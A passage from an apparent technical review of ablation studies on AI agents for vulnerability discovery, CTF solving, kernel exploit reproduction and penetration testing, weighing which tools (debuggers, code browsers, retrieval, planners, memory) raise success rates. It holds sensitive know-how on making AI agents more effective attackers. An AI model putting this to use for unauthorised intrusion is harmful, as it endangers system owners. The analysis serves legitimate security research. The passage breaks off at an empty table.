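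A Naptime attempt can also run to 16 steps, while an attempt with the bare prompt takes one model call. If a step is roughly one call, one Naptime attempt is closer in computation to 20 bare attempts than to one. Compared that way on memory corruption, GPT-4 Turbo scores 0.36 in Naptime and 0.42 with the detector and repeated guessing, or 0.32 for both in the rerun. GPT-3.5 Turbo and Gemini 1.5 Pro also do better by guessing, and only Gemini 1.5 Flash does better in Naptime. This reverses the result for memory corruption, but GPT-4 Turbo still does better in Naptime on buffer overflows, where one Naptime attempt scores 0.71 and 20 bare attempts score 0.20. The comparison is rough, because many runs may end early and later steps have longer prompts.

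Removing the shortcut hurt the GPT models most. GPT-4 Turbo's score over 20 attempts in Naptime fell from 0.76 to 0.55, and its lead over the detector alone fell from 34 points to 23. GPT-3.5 Turbo's lead shrank from 18 points to 7, while the Gemini models' leads barely changed. For the GPT models, part of the tools' apparent benefit had come from having more chances to hit an easy crash by luck. *Project Naptime* gives the 0.76 score in its introduction, but that score includes the shortcut. The best score without it is Gemini 1.5 Pro's 0.58.

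### More attempts or longer runs

Two further changes did not alter the tools. Doubling the number of attempts from 20 to 40 raised Gemini 1.5 Pro's score on the original tests from 0.60 to 0.68, and Gemini 1.5 Flash's from 0.53 to 0.67. Doubling the maximum length of each attempt from 16 steps to 32 raised Gemini 1.5 Pro's score to 0.76 over 20 attempts. Both changes double the maximum total number of steps, but longer attempts improved Gemini 1.5 Pro's score by twice as much. They also brought it level with GPT-4 Turbo's original score, so raising the step limit closed a gap that might otherwise have been mistaken for a difference between models.

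The code browser may partly explain why 16 steps were too few. The bare prompt included the whole source file, whereas the agent had to request it piece by piece. In the published run, five of the ten tool calls were requests for code. An agent that makes one or two more mistakes than in that run could run out of steps before it has a working input. This would also explain Gemini 1.5 Pro's poor result on a single attempt, although Glazunov and Brand did not test the explanation.

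### Why the tools have no separate price

Naptime shows that an equipped agent can do far better than a model that has to answer at once. With the agent setup, GPT-4 Turbo went from fully solving none of the buffer overflow tasks to solving essentially all of them. But besides leaving out the tools, the bare prompt ruled out written reasoning and any chance to see a failed attempt. Lifting those restrictions might have produced much of the gain, so the result does not show that the agent needed security tools. GPT-4's large gain on InterCode's database queries came from repeated attempts and feedback, without a debugger.

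Glazunov and Brand did not isolate the effect of the debugger or the code browser. To measure the debugger's contribution, they would have had to replace it with a tool that only runs the program and returns its output, and keep everything else the same. To measure the code browser's, they could have pasted the source into the prompt instead. The code browser probably made no difference or lowered scores on programs of about 100 lines. They built it for large codebases, which the benchmark does not contain, and call it excessive for tasks this simple. The Python tool is a more plausible source of the gain on buffer overflows, where an input one byte too long can fail, but they did not test the agent without it either.

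Google's researchers also observed that smaller models struggled to chain the tools within one run, although Gemini 1.5 Flash doubled its single-attempt score on the revised memory tests.

Later work supports the idea that debugging tools matter for some tasks. *Agentic Vulnerability Reasoning on COTS Binaries* (2026) examined commercial programs that come without source code. It found that general agents came close to specialised ones at finding flaws but struggled to prove them in a debugger. The general agents became competitive at proving flaws once they had tools for exploring binaries and for debugging. They received these tools as a package, so the gain again belongs to both together.

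### Big Sleep

Naptime developed into Big Sleep, a joint project of Project Zero and Google DeepMind. In its first account of the agent, Google Project Zero (2024) described a search for bugs in SQLite, a widely used database engine. The team gave the agent recent code changes, one at a time, and asked it to look for related problems that the developers had not fixed. The team considered this method, called variant analysis, a better fit for language models than an open-ended search because it starts from a concrete theory about where a bug might be.

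Running on Gemini 1.5 Pro, the agent found an exploitable memory error, which the developers fixed the same day, before it reached an official release. The agent's first test input failed because it needed a module missing from that build. The agent then used the code browser to look for a built-in alternative and eventually produced an input that crashed the program. The code browser was useful in a codebase this large. As in the Naptime example, though, detection depended on how the team had built the target. Their build included a debugging check that stopped the program at the faulty value, and release builds omit that check.

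The team then tried to find the same bug by *fuzzing*, which means running a program on huge numbers of automatically varied inputs, but had not found it after 150 CPU-hours. The team still thought a fuzzer built for the specific target would probably be at least as effective as the agent. The fuzzing test compares the agent with another technique, so it doesn't show what any one part of the agent adds. The team also gave no success rate across the changes it tried.

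In July 2025, Google Cloud said that Big Sleep, combined with threat intelligence, had identified an SQLite flaw that attackers were about to use. SecurityWeek's *Google Says AI Agent Thwarted Exploitation of Critical Vulnerability* noted that the company declined to explain how. In August, Google announced the first 20 vulnerabilities that the agent had found in open-source software, as Çelebi (2025) reported in *Google unveils Big Sleep AI for vulnerability detection*. Without a comparison to a version of the agent that lacked some component and searched the same code, we can't credit these finds to any one component.

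Google published more results in 2026, but they compare models rather than components. Popa and Flynn (2026) count the distinct confirmed problems that three models found in V8, the Chrome browser's JavaScript engine, with the same number of calls (*Introducing Gemini 3.5 Flash Cyber*). The security-trained model found 55, the standard version of the same model found 47, and Claude Opus 4.6 found 36. The Chrome security team, which had worked on both Naptime and Big Sleep, built a new harness early that year. Google's *Stronger with every update* (2026) lists the team's later additions to it: support for several models, a knowledge base of past vulnerabilities and code changes, files in which developers explain what the code should trust, a critic agent with its own context, and repeated scans. Researchers could switch off several of these components one at a time, but the team gives no separate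 result for any of them.

None of these publications isolates the effect of any one component of Big Sleep, and outsiders cannot run that test because Google has not disclosed the agent's architecture, as Park and Yun (2026) point out in *Agentic Fuzzing*. They built an open system for the same kind of search, with four specialised agents working in sequence, and it found 9 bugs from 100 starting examples. A single agent that divided up the work itself did about as well.

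*FuzzingBrain V2* (2026) did remove one part at a time from another open system. Without the verifier, the system found 30 vulnerabilities instead of 36 under the same resource limits. A net loss of six is statistically significant under the exact test only if the version without the verifier found nothing that the full system missed, and some of the reduced versions did find such vulnerabilities.

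## Removing one part at a time from capture-the-flag agents

In December 2024, Palisade Research tested a capture-the-flag agent by changing one part of it at a time. The full agent in *Hacking CTFs with Plain Agents* solved 81 of 85 InterCode-CTF tasks. In this agent, GPT-4o wrote a thought before each command, a method known as ReAct. A stronger model, o1-preview, wrote one plan before turn 12. The agent had five attempts per task, with 30 turns in each, and a task counted as solved if any attempt succeeded.

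| Change to the full agent | Tasks solved (of 85) | Difference |
|---|---|---|
| None | 81 | |
| GPT-4o writes the plan instead of o1-preview | 79 | −2 |
| No planning step | 78 | −3 |
| No extra packages in the container | 78 | −3 |
| Commands time out after 10 seconds instead of 5 minutes | 78 | −3 |
| 10 turns instead of 30 | 77 | −4 |
| No structured output | 73 | −8 |
| GPT-4o-mini instead of GPT-4o for thoughts and commands | 71 | −10 |

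Only the last two losses are large enough to be statistically significant on an exact McNemar test. The loss of ten would be significant even if the smaller model had solved all four tasks that the full agent left unsolved (p = 0.031). The loss of eight is significant only if the version without structured output solved at most two of those four. It also narrowly misses the stricter threshold often used for seven comparisons (0.05 divided by seven).

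*Structured output* is a feature of OpenAI's models that forces each reply into fixed fields, so the harness always finds the command in the same place. Without it, the harness had to extract commands from free text, as the original InterCode harness does. Palisade had adopted the feature because it helped the agent write valid commands and submit flags in the right format. Removing structured output caused a larger loss than removing any other harness component, but it is part of the general loop that a plain coding agent also needs. Without the extra packages, which included a password cracker and network scanners, the agent solved only three fewer tasks, too small a difference to show whether the packages helped.

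Allowing five attempts may hide losses of reliability, since an agent with a 50% chance per attempt still solves a task in five attempts 97% of the time. Contamination may also have reduced the losses. Besides the nine flags from its contamination check, Palisade found a run in which the agent took a web address from a different task and submitted that task's flag. It concluded that the models had probably seen part of the benchmark in training.

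### EnIGMA's interactive tools

Palisade barred its agent from using interactive programs. A few months earlier, Talor Abramovich and colleagues had introduced EnIGMA, an agent built around such programs. An ordinary shell tool returns a command's output when the command ends, but a debugger stays open and waits for the next instruction. With only a shell tool, a model has to write all its debugger instructions before it sees what the program does.

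Models often make mistakes with interactive tools. In *D-CIPHER*, Udeshi, Shao and colleagues (2025) describe runs in which Gemini 1.5 Flash started radare2, an interactive program for analysing binaries, and then typed radare2 commands into the ordinary shell. Another agent wrote a Python script to control GDB, the standard Linux debugger, and failed to fix its errors in several tries.

EnIGMA keeps such programs open between the model's turns. *Cyber-Zero* (Zhuo, Wang et al., 2025) lists its commands. With the debugger, the model can start a session, set a breakpoint (a point where the program pauses), continue, step through instructions or run any other GDB command. The server-connection tool connects to a remote machine and sends one line at a time, including raw bytes, so the model can read each reply before choosing the next input. EnIGMA also has commands for decompiling and disassembling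 a program.

The third distinctive component is an output summariser, a separate model call that condenses long command output before the main model reads it. Zhuo and colleagues used a simpler summariser in EnIGMA+, their revised version, because decompiler output can exceed some models' context windows. A companion paper, *Training Language Model Agents to Find Vulnerabilities with CTF-Dojo* (Zhuo, Wang and colleagues, 2025), calls the original summariser "context-heavy". EnIGMA+ also replaces EnIGMA's budget of $3 per task with a limit of 40 turns, so comparing the two versions would not isolate the summariser's effect.

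Palisade compared its own result with EnIGMA's 72 of 100 InterCode tasks and argued that interactive tools are unnecessary for strong performance. But Palisade's agent had five attempts at each task, and Palisade left out 15 tasks, most of which depended on internet resources no longer available. An interactive debugger should help most with binary exploitation, in which the solver takes control of a compiled program, usually through a memory error, but only one of the remaining 85 tasks was in that category.

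Udeshi and colleagues provide a better comparison. They used newer models to rerun the older baseline agent from NYU CTF Bench, which has external tools but no interactive sessions. They compared its results with EnIGMA's published totals and did not rerun EnIGMA. With Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the older agent solved 13.0% of the 200 challenges and EnIGMA 13.5%, a difference of one challenge. The table converts their percentages into challenges solved, listing the older agent before EnIGMA.

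| Category | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | GPT-4o | GPT-4 Turbo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Binary exploitation | 3 / 7 | 2 / 3 | 2 / 2 |
| Reverse engineering | 11 / 9 | 5 / 7 | 5 / 5 |
| Cryptography | 4 / 4 | 2 / 2 | 1 / 1 |
| Forensics | 3 / 3 | 0 / 2 | 0 / 2 |
| Web | 1 / 0 | 0 / 1 | 0 / 0 |
| Miscellaneous | 4 / 4 | 3 / 4 | 4 / 4 |
| All | 26 / 27 | 12 / 19 | 12 / 14 |

With Claude, the overall results are nearly tied but differ by category. EnIGMA solved four more binary-exploitation challenges, but two fewer in reverse engineering and one fewer in web security. An interactive debugger and a live server connection would be expected to help with binary exploitation. However, a lead of four is too small to pass the exact test, and it shrinks to one with GPT-4o and zero with GPT-4 Turbo. Interactive tools are also not essential for binary-exploitation challenges, since one version of D-CIPHER solved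 11 of them with Claude without such tools.

The largest overall gain was seven challenges, with GPT-4o. That gain is statistically significant under the exact test only if EnIGMA missed at most one of the challenges that the older agent solved.

The model versions may not match exactly. EnIGMA's paper first appeared in September 2024, while Udeshi and colleagues used an October version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and a November version of GPT-4o. They credit the older agent's good results to recent improvements in the models. If they are right, EnIGMA might have kept a larger lead with the same versions. Their GPT-4 Turbo dates from April 2024, so the GPT-4 Turbo results are probably the best matched, and they differ by only two challenges.

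EnIGMA did not consistently beat the older agent on other benchmarks. With Claude, EnIGMA solved eight Cybench tasks (20%) and the older agent solved six (15%), but on 50 challenges from the training site HackTheBox, EnIGMA solved 13 (26%) and the older agent solved 19 (38%). All 50 are cryptography or reverse-engineering challenges, so they did not test binary exploitation, where EnIGMA appears strong. With GPT-4 Turbo, however, EnIGMA did better on the same set, solving 18.4% against the older agent's 10%. With GPT-4o, the two agents scored the same on both benchmarks.

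Judging by the logs, less specialised tools may account for some of EnIGMA's successes. Udeshi and colleagues examined a cryptography challenge that EnIGMA solved with GPT-4o and D-CIPHER did not. They credit EnIGMA's commands for reading and editing long files, which let it refine one script over several turns. On a reverse-engineering challenge where a debugger might have helped, EnIGMA with Claude submitted guesses at the flag without analysing the program in detail, while D-CIPHER solved the challenge.

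### CTFAgent: retrieval and a better environment

In *Measuring and Augmenting Large Language Models for Solving Capture-the-Flag Challenges*, Ji, Wu and colleagues (2025) removed two larger components from their agent, CTFAgent. They first quizzed models on knowledge taken from 1,084 published CTF solutions. GPT-4 Turbo answered 86% of the multiple-choice questions correctly, but only 52% when it had to produce the answer itself. They concluded that models know most of the relevant techniques but often fail to connect them to the specific situation.

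CTFAgent's retrieval component is meant to make that connection at two points. When the model reads a piece of code, the harness searches for similar vulnerable code and returns the two closest pieces of knowledge. When the model later proposes an attack, the harness searches again for more specific advice on carrying it out.

The other component is an augmented environment with three parts. The first is a set of commands for holding a live network session, much like EnIGMA's connection tool. The second is written hints, such as a reminder to read the decompiled code before analysing the raw instructions. The third is IDA Pro, a commercial decompiler whose output Ji and colleagues found more readable than that of Ghidra, which earlier agents used. The researchers removed all three parts at once, so their test cannot show which part caused any loss in performance.

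All versions used GPT-4 Turbo, with one run of at most 30 rounds per challenge. On InterCode-CTF, the numbers solved were:

| Category (challenges) | Full agent | Without retrieval | Without environment | InterCode baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Binary exploitation (4) | 2 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| Reverse engineering (27) | 19 | 13 | 16 | 7 |
| Cryptography (19) | 11 | 6 | 10 | 5 |
| Forensics (15) | 9 | 6 | 6 | 5 |
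| Web (2) | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Miscellaneous (33) | 30 | 30 | 27 | 20 |
| All (100) | 73 | 59 | 61 | 39 |

The agent solved 14 fewer challenges without retrieval and 12 fewer without the environment. Both drops would be statistically significant under the exact test unless the reduced version also solved many challenges that the full agent missed. Most of the drop without retrieval was in reverse engineering and cryptography.

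If we treat the InterCode baseline as CTFAgent with both components removed, we can estimate how the components interact. The estimate is rough because the baseline is a separate harness. It comes to 73 − 59 − 61 + 39 = −8, so the gains from the two components overlap. Retrieval adds 22 solved challenges to the baseline, but only 14 to an agent that already has the better environment.

On NYU CTF Bench the pattern is different:

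| Category (challenges) | Full agent | Without retrieval | Without environment | NYU baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Binary exploitation (38) | 3 | 2 | 2 | 5.08% |
| Reverse engineering (51) | 6 | 6 | 3 | 9.80% |
| Cryptography (53) | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0% |
| Forensics (15) | 3 | 1 | 0 | 5.26% |
| Web (19) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1.92% |
| Miscellaneous (24) | 4 | 3 | 2 | 0% |
| All (200) | 18 | 13 | 8 | 4% (8) |

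Here the environment mattered more. The full agent solved 18 of 200 challenges. Without the environment it solved 8, the same as the baseline, so retrieval added nothing without the better tools. Without retrieval it solved 13, a drop too small to be significant on the exact test. (Ji and colleagues print 7.5% for this version, but 13 of 200 is 6.5%.) The estimated interaction is 18 − 13 − 8 + 8 = +5. On these harder challenges, advice may be useful only to an agent with the tools to follow it, although the numbers are small and the baseline scores come from the earlier paper by Shao and colleagues.

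In a few categories, the version without the environment did worse than the baseline. It solved none of the four binary-exploitation challenges on InterCode, where the baseline solved one. In reverse engineering on NYU CTF Bench, it solved three, while the baseline's 9.80% works out to five. Ji and colleagues take these cases as a sign that the missing component is critical to their design. Retrieved advice might mislead an agent that can't carry it out, but gaps of one or two challenges in single runs may also be due to chance.

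The third such case, forensics on NYU CTF Bench, is probably a labelling error. The baseline's 5.26% can't be a share of the 15 forensics challenges, but it is one in 19, and there are 19 web challenges. The 1.92% given for web is one in 52, which is close to the number of cryptography challenges. When Udeshi and colleagues reran the baseline with GPT-4 Turbo, it solved no forensics challenges and one cryptography challenge.

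Ji and colleagues also recorded how often each version identified the right vulnerability on InterCode, even if it never got the flag. They conclude that the environment matters mainly in the later stage, when the agent exploits a flaw it has found. Their counts suggest otherwise:

| Version | Identified the flaw | Solved | Solved, as a share of identified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full agent | 82 | 73 | 89% |
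| Without retrieval | 76 | 59 | 78% |
| Without environment | 69 | 61 | 88% |

Without the environment, the agent identified 13 fewer flaws but turned almost the same share of those it found into flags. Retrieval made more difference at this later stage of turning flaws into flags. The decompiler's more readable output could explain the environment's effect, since a model can't find a flaw in a program it can't read, but only a test that removed the decompiler alone could confirm this.

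### Debuggers

In *Patch-to-PoC*, Pu, Li and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of removing a debugger, which the Naptime and EnIGMA comparisons did not. Their agent, K-Repro, receives a security fix for the Linux kernel and must write a program that crashes the unfixed version. They used 100 bugs that researchers had already exploited in a Google reward programme. They removed the GDB debugger tools and every mention of them in the prompt, told the agent not to install a replacement, and checked the logs to confirm that it hadn't.

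| Version | GPT-5.1 Codex Max, highest reasoning setting | GPT-5.1 Codex, medium setting |
|---|---|---|
| Full agent | 56 | 47 |
| Without the debugger | 55 | 47 |
| Without high-level instructions in the prompt | 50 | 46 |
| Without specialised command-line utilities | 46 | 50 |
| Without the developers' description of the fix | 39 | 36 |

Removing the debugger reduced the number of successes by one with the stronger model and did not reduce it with the other. Two runs of the full agent with the stronger model and the same setup differed by more than that. They succeeded on 56 and 52 bugs, and 18 bugs had different outcomes in the two runs.

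When they had the debugger, the agents set breakpoints on 62 of the 100 bugs with the stronger model and 60 with the other, and nearly always reached them. Debugging made up about 24 of 130 tool calls per bug with the stronger model. Pu and colleagues read ten successful runs and found that the agents mostly used GDB to confirm that their program had reached the right code or changed the right value, and rarely corrected the program based on what they saw.

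A second test supports this reading. When Pu and colleagues removed the instructions to form and check hypotheses, successful runs that used breakpoints fell from 33 to 5 with the stronger model and from 38 to 1 with the other. Total successes fell much less, by six and one respectively. Without the instructions, the agents used the debugger mainly in runs that failed, probably because they turned to it only when stuck. The debugger would therefore look harmful to someone who saw only the usage logs.

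The debugger may have added so little because, even without it, K-Repro could read the kernel's messages and had a detector that reports memory errors in the kernel as soon as they occur. The harder part was also understanding the bug. Pu and colleagues examined 13 bugs that no version reproduced, and in 8 of them the agent had misunderstood the cause or understood it only partly. A debugger could have exposed such mistakes but rarely did.

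Removing the developers' written description of the fix had a much larger effect, cutting successes by 17 with the stronger model and by 11 with the other. Exact tests on the task-by-task changes that Pu and colleagues report give p-values of 0.002 and 0.043. A run in *CyberBinGym* (2026), where agents work from compiled programs, shows a similar dependence on information about the bug. A Codex agent that had both the vulnerable and the fixed version compared them and found what the fix had changed. When it had only the vulnerable version, it kept surveying the program and never reached the faulty part.

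Without the command-line utilities, which configure parts of the kernel such as its firewall, the agents wrote more of their programs against the kernel's own interfaces and read more source code to learn how. In one case, the full agent made a mistake in a message to the kernel and used a utility to get around it. Without the utility, the agent read the code that handles such messages, corrected its mistake and still triggered the bug. Removing the utilities lost ten bugs with the stronger model and gained three with the other. The loss could be real, but Pu and colleagues did not find it statistically significant.

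Debuggers made more difference in *DebugHarness* (2026), whose agent fixes vulnerabilities instead of exploiting them. It resolved 179 of 200 vulnerabilities (89.5%) with all its tools, 164 (82.0%) with only a standard GDB, and 154 (77.0%) with no debugger. Both losses are statistically significant. Standard GDB accounts for 10 of the 25 extra repairs, and the other 15 depend on two additions: a tool that replays the same run exactly, and one that shows how the program has laid out its memory. These results don't conflict with K-Repro's, because the two studies differ in task, tools and software. A debugger may help a repair agent more because the agent has to trace a failure back to its cause, whereas K-Repro starts from a fix that already points towards the flaw.

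K-Repro's agents used a debugger that didn't help them much. In ordinary programming, agents often don't open one at all. *Do Coding Agents Still Need a Debugger?* (2026) gave three models an optional debugger for locating faults in code, and they used it in at most 0.9% of runs on unmodified programs. Two of the models usually ran pieces of code instead, and the third mostly used no tools. When encouraged to use the debugger, they did so in 20% to 100% of runs, depending on the model. But two of the three had already obtained most of the resulting gain in accuracy when the tools were optional, at a fraction of the cost, so most of their gain came from something other than the debugger.

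The debugger's effect also depends on how the harness offers it. In *debug-gym* (2025), which also covers ordinary bugs, having a debugger from the start tended to hurt weaker models and help stronger ones. When the agent received it only after five failed attempts at a fix, every model did better than without it. *Pdb or Not to Be* (2026) reports that in Debug2Fix, a repair agent, giving the debugger directly to the main agent was ineffective, but giving it to a specialised sub-agent improved repairs.

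### Decompilers and code browsers

The closest available test of decompilers changes how the model receives their output. In *Humans vs. Machines* (2026), agents had to work out what compiled programs do. In the normal version, they requested code through tool calls. In the other versions, the prompt contained the whole program, either as the output of one of four decompilers or as machine instructions in readable form.

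Full access to the code strongly affected how well some agents understood the programs, but the effect depended on the program and the form of the code, and was concentrated among models with publicly available weights. Of 90 comparisons for individual models, 15 remained significant after correction for multiple testing, and in all 15 every run with the full code beat every run with tools. The researchers point out that the agents could have retrieved the same functions themselves. Full access spared them the work of searching, choosing tools and piecing fragments together. A study that only removed the decompiler tool would not separate the value of readable code from the effort of requesting it.

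*Sifting the Noise* (2026) tested whether an agent running Claude Sonnet 4 could recognise false alarms from programs that scan source code for flaws. The agent recognised 95.5% of them, while the same model with a plain prompt recognised 36.4%. Giving the model the files that the agent had opened, but no way to explore them, left the rate at 36.4%. The researchers credit the agent's gain to moving between files and working over several turns. A version that had to answer in one step misjudged 14 cases that the full agent had judged correctly. Twelve of these were warnings about unused variables, a rather simple kind of alert, where the model saw the line that creates a variable but couldn't search for later uses.

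*QLCoder* (2025) removed a code browser more directly. Its agent runs on Claude Code and writes search queries to detect a known vulnerability in source code. It succeeded on 50% of vulnerabilities with all its tools, 25% without the code browser, 20% without documentation lookup, and 25% without a store of the code's parsed structure. Claude Code with none of the three, but with feedback on its attempts, succeeded on 10%. The losses from removing each tool separately total 80 points, twice the 40-point loss from removing all three at once, so much of the benefit depends on having all of them. All these rates are multiples of 5%, so the test set probably had about 20 vulnerabilities. If it had 20, the agent succeeded on five fewer without the code browser, one short of the difference needed to pass the exact test.

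Pu and colleagues did not remove K-Repro's code browser, although the agents called it about 40 times per bug. One case suggests what the browser can contribute. Only one version of the agent triggered a particular bug in the kernel's encryption code, and it was the only one to search that code in depth. It found that the bug appears only when the kernel processes requests in one specific way, and it forced the kernel to do so. The other versions had the same browser but mostly read the files that declare the functions, not the code that implements them.

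## Adding planning, memory and error correction to penetration-testing agents

Planners, persistent memory and error correction are meant to help an agent throughout a penetration test, whereas a debugger or decompiler helps with its current step. A test can take hundreds of steps across several machines.

### How PentestGPT v2 chooses its next step

Deng and colleagues published PentestGPT v2 in February 2026. It is a single agent that keeps its possible lines of attack in a tree and works through the same cycle until it reaches its goal or runs out of budget:

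1. **Choose a branch.** The planner starts from each branch's *promise*, an estimate between 0 and 1 of its chance of success. It adds a bonus for branches the agent has rarely tried, subtracts half of the branch's difficulty index, and picks the branch with the highest result.
2. **Choose a mode.** If the difficulty index is below 0.3, the agent attacks. If it is above 0.6, the agent gathers more information. In between, the language model decides.
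3. **Act.** The agent calls a tool through its typed interface. Some tools belong to *skills*, prepared sequences that switch to another tool if the first one fails.
4. **Update.** The harness stores new facts in the database and adjusts the promise. A success moves it 30% of the way towards 1, and a failure moves it 30% of the way towards 0.1. The planner drops a branch whose index stays above 0.8 after three attempts, but reconsiders it if the agent later finds a password that might help.

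The difficulty index combines four signals, each between 0 and 1:

D = 0.3 × H + 0.3 × (1 − E) + 0.2 × C + 0.2 × (1 − S)

H is the model's estimate of the remaining steps, scaled from 0 for the shortest active branch to 1 for the longest. In a pilot study, these estimates were off by 4.2 steps on average but ranked the branches fairly well (rank correlation 0.71), so the formula uses only relative values. E is the average strength of the evidence along the branch, from 0.3 for a guess to 1.0 for a working password. C is the share of the context window in use. S is the share of successful attempts on the branch, smoothed so that one early failure doesn't reduce it to zero. The usual smoothing is (successes + 1) / (attempts + 2).

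Deng and colleagues give an example of a branch with four findings: an identified service (0.3), a software version with known flaws (0.5), a login form (0.3) and a confirmed injection flaw (0.8). The average is E = 0.475. Suppose also that H is 0.5, the context is a quarter full, and one of two attempts has succeeded, so that S = 0.5. Then

D = 0.15 + 0.158 + 0.05 + 0.10 = 0.458

and the model decides whether to attack. If the next three attempts fail, S drops to 2/7. If this is now also the longest branch and the context is 40% full, D rises to 0.68 and the agent goes back to gathering information.

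The formula makes it hard to drop a branch while the context is fairly empty. The evidence score is never below 0.3, so even the longest branch, after any number of failures, can't score above 0.8 until the context is 45% full. After exactly three failures, it can't do so until the context is 65% full. The harness starts compressing the context as it approaches 40% full, which lowers C and so delays dropping the branch.

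For each prompt, the memory component uses the tree to select the actions that led to the current branch, the facts about the current target, and short summaries of neighbouring branches.

On a practice machine called Falafel, the original PentestGPT found a scrambled administrator password and made 47 failed attempts to crack it. PentestGPT v2 also failed at first, but its rising difficulty index led it to look for other ways to log in. It then retrieved documentation on a weakness in how the site compared passwords, and its database stored the passwords it needed for later stages. Planning, retrieval and memory all contributed, so the example can't show how much each one helped.

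The agent failed on one machine in the same benchmark, PlayerTwo, which uses a custom protocol with no public documentation. The planner dropped the right branch after three failed attempts. Deng and colleagues acknowledge that the index can't distinguish a difficult but solvable problem from one that requires a new idea.

### The build-up test

Deng and colleagues started with an agent that had a shell and a memory of recent steps, then added three components in a fixed order. All versions used GPT-5.2 in thinking mode.

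| Version | XBOW (104 tasks) | Machines fully taken over (of 13) | GOAD hosts (of 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base agent | 54% | 8 | 2 |
| + typed tools and skills | 68% | 9 | 2 |
| + tree search with difficulty index | 77% | 11 | 3 |
| + memory | 85% | 12 | 4 |

The 13 machines come from the training sites HackTheBox and VulnHub, and each requires a complete attack with 9 to 22 subtasks. On XBOW, the percentages correspond to about 56, 71, 80 and 88 tasks. The 85% result is the best of three trials, which averaged 83% with a standard deviation of 2.4 points.

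The full agent is clearly better than the base agent on XBOW. The gain from each component is less certain, because Deng and colleagues don't report which tasks changed. Dhakal and colleagues saw 22 task outcomes change between two identical runs. If adding a component also changed 22 outcomes, it would need a net gain of 12 tasks to pass the exact McNemar test. The gain of about 15 from tools would pass, but the gains of 9 from tree search and 8 from memory would not. Those two would pass if few tasks went from solved to unsolved.

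Each gain also depends on the order in which the components were added. The tools added nothing on GOAD, but the agent had no planner or memory at that point. If the planner needs reliable tools to carry out its choices, the full agent might well compromise one fewer host without them. Memory was added last, so its gains of 8 points on XBOW and one host on GOAD show its effect in an agent that already has tools and tree search.

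The test covers four of the eight possible combinations of the three components. None of the four has memory without tree search, so the test doesn't show whether a database of passwords and hosts would help a simpler agent. It might help more, because an agent that switches between ideas has more to forget, or less, because the harness uses the tree to select facts for the prompt. A reasonable test would be a version that copies every fact about the current host into the prompt. Deng and colleagues say that memory provides the persistent passwords required for the fourth GOAD host, but notes in an ordinary file might have been enough.

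Deng and colleagues also added the tree and the difficulty index together, but a tuning experiment with GPT-4o on 30 retired practice machines partly separates their effects. The agent completed 68.4% of subtasks when the planner ignored difficulty in choosing branches, 73.8% with the chosen difficulty weight of 0.5, and 69.8% with a weight of 1. Its backtracking rate rose from 12% to 34% and then to 51%, so the penalty did change its behaviour, and too strong a penalty made it give up too readily. The gain of 5.4 points is probably optimistic, since they chose the weight that scored best on these same machines.

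### Why one machine is weak evidence

A gain of one machine or one host can easily be due to chance. He and colleagues cite a study in which agents repeated an identical attack scenario 100 times each, with success rates from 25% to 85% depending on the model. If an agent takes over a machine in half of its attempts, two identical copies run once each will get different results on that machine half the time. If each copy gets three attempts and keeps the best result, they will still differ 22% of the time.

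GOAD hosts are even weaker evidence, because they belong to one network and a password from one can give access to another. The full agent took over the same four hosts in all three trials, which suggests that its result there is stable. However, three trials on one network can't show that memory would help the agent take over an additional host on a different network.

The table also doesn't show that a specialised harness is necessary, because its base agent isn't one of the plain coding agents in current use. *MazeRunner* (2026) reran PentestGPT v2 on ten newer machines and found that it completed only 2 to 4 percentage points more subtasks than Claude Code with the same model.

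### APT-Agent: all four combinations of two modules

Li and colleagues tested every combination of two modules in APT-Agent, so their result doesn't depend on which module they added first. The agent ran on GPT-4o and attacked seven services on a deliberately vulnerable practice machine, ten times each. A run succeeded if the agent retrieved a particular file.

The first component, the *rectification module*, replaces invented module names in commands for Metasploit, a widely used collection of attack modules. It takes the last part of an invented name and finds the real module whose last part has the most similar spelling. The similarity is

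1 − (single-character edits needed) / (length of the longer name)

so "http_versions" and "http_version" score 1 − 1/13 = 0.92. In a separate test on 78 invented names, this method found a suitable real module for about 52% of them, while retrieval by meaning managed only 5%. Retrieval may find documents on the right subject, but a command needs the exact name. The rectifier also fills in missing settings, such as the port number, so removing it takes away more than name correction.

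The second component, the *context management module* (CMM), is a very small memory. For each attempt, it stores the round number, the command, and whether it succeeded. It keeps separate logs for breaking in and for retrieving the file, and adds the relevant log to the next prompt. It doesn't store the commands' output or keep a log of the initial scan. Unlike the database in PentestGPT v2, it is a list of what the agent has tried, meant mainly to stop the agent from repeating failed commands.

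The table shows the number of successful runs out of 70:

| | Without CMM | With CMM |
|---|---|---|
| **Without rectifier** | 38 | 50 |
| **With rectifier** | 46 | 59 |

The rectifier adds 8 successes without the CMM and 9 with it. The CMM adds 12 without the rectifier and 13 with it. The interaction is therefore

I = 59 − 50 − 46 + 38 = 1

or 1.4 percentage points. The two effects almost exactly add up, which makes sense if the modules fix different problems: the rectifier makes a command valid, and the CMM discourages the agent from repeating it if it fails. In this agent, a removal test and a build-up test would give nearly the same value for each module.

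The estimate is imprecise, though. If the 280 runs are independent, the margin of error on the interaction is about 15 runs in either direction, so the modules could still help or hinder each other considerably. The finding of no interaction also depends on measuring each module's effect as a number of failures prevented rather than a share. If each module prevented a fixed share of failures, the CMM would reduce the 32 failures to 20, and the rectifier would prevent a quarter of those, leaving 15. The full agent failed only 11 times, so by this measure the modules appear to help each other slightly.

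Running all four combinations also gives more evidence about each module. The full agent succeeded in 59 runs and the version without the rectifier in 50, a difference with a p-value of about 0.10 on Fisher's exact test for unpaired runs. Across all four versions, agents with the rectifier succeeded in 105 of 140 runs and agents without it in 88 (p ≈ 0.04). The difference is much clearer for the CMM, with 109 successes against 84. These calculations treat repeated runs on the same seven services as independent, so they are weak evidence about other services.

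Some of the supporting figures don't fit the experiment as described. Li and colleagues report that, on one service, the CMM reduced the average number of rounds to retrieve the file from 52 to 3, but they also say each stage was limited to 30 rounds. They count 53 uses of Metasploit modules across the ablation runs, of which 16 had invented names and the rectifier fixed 10. But the full agent alone, which breaks in through Metasploit, succeeded 59 times, so the count probably covers only some of the runs.

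The size of the CMM's effect depends on how much history the agent kept without it. Li and colleagues built APT-Agent with LangChain, a software library that keeps no history unless the developer adds a memory component. The version without the CMM may therefore have had no record of its failed commands, whereas even a plain coding agent keeps a transcript.

A smaller experiment compared the CMM with other ways of keeping history:

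| Memory | Successful runs (of 5) | Repeated commands |
|---|---|---|
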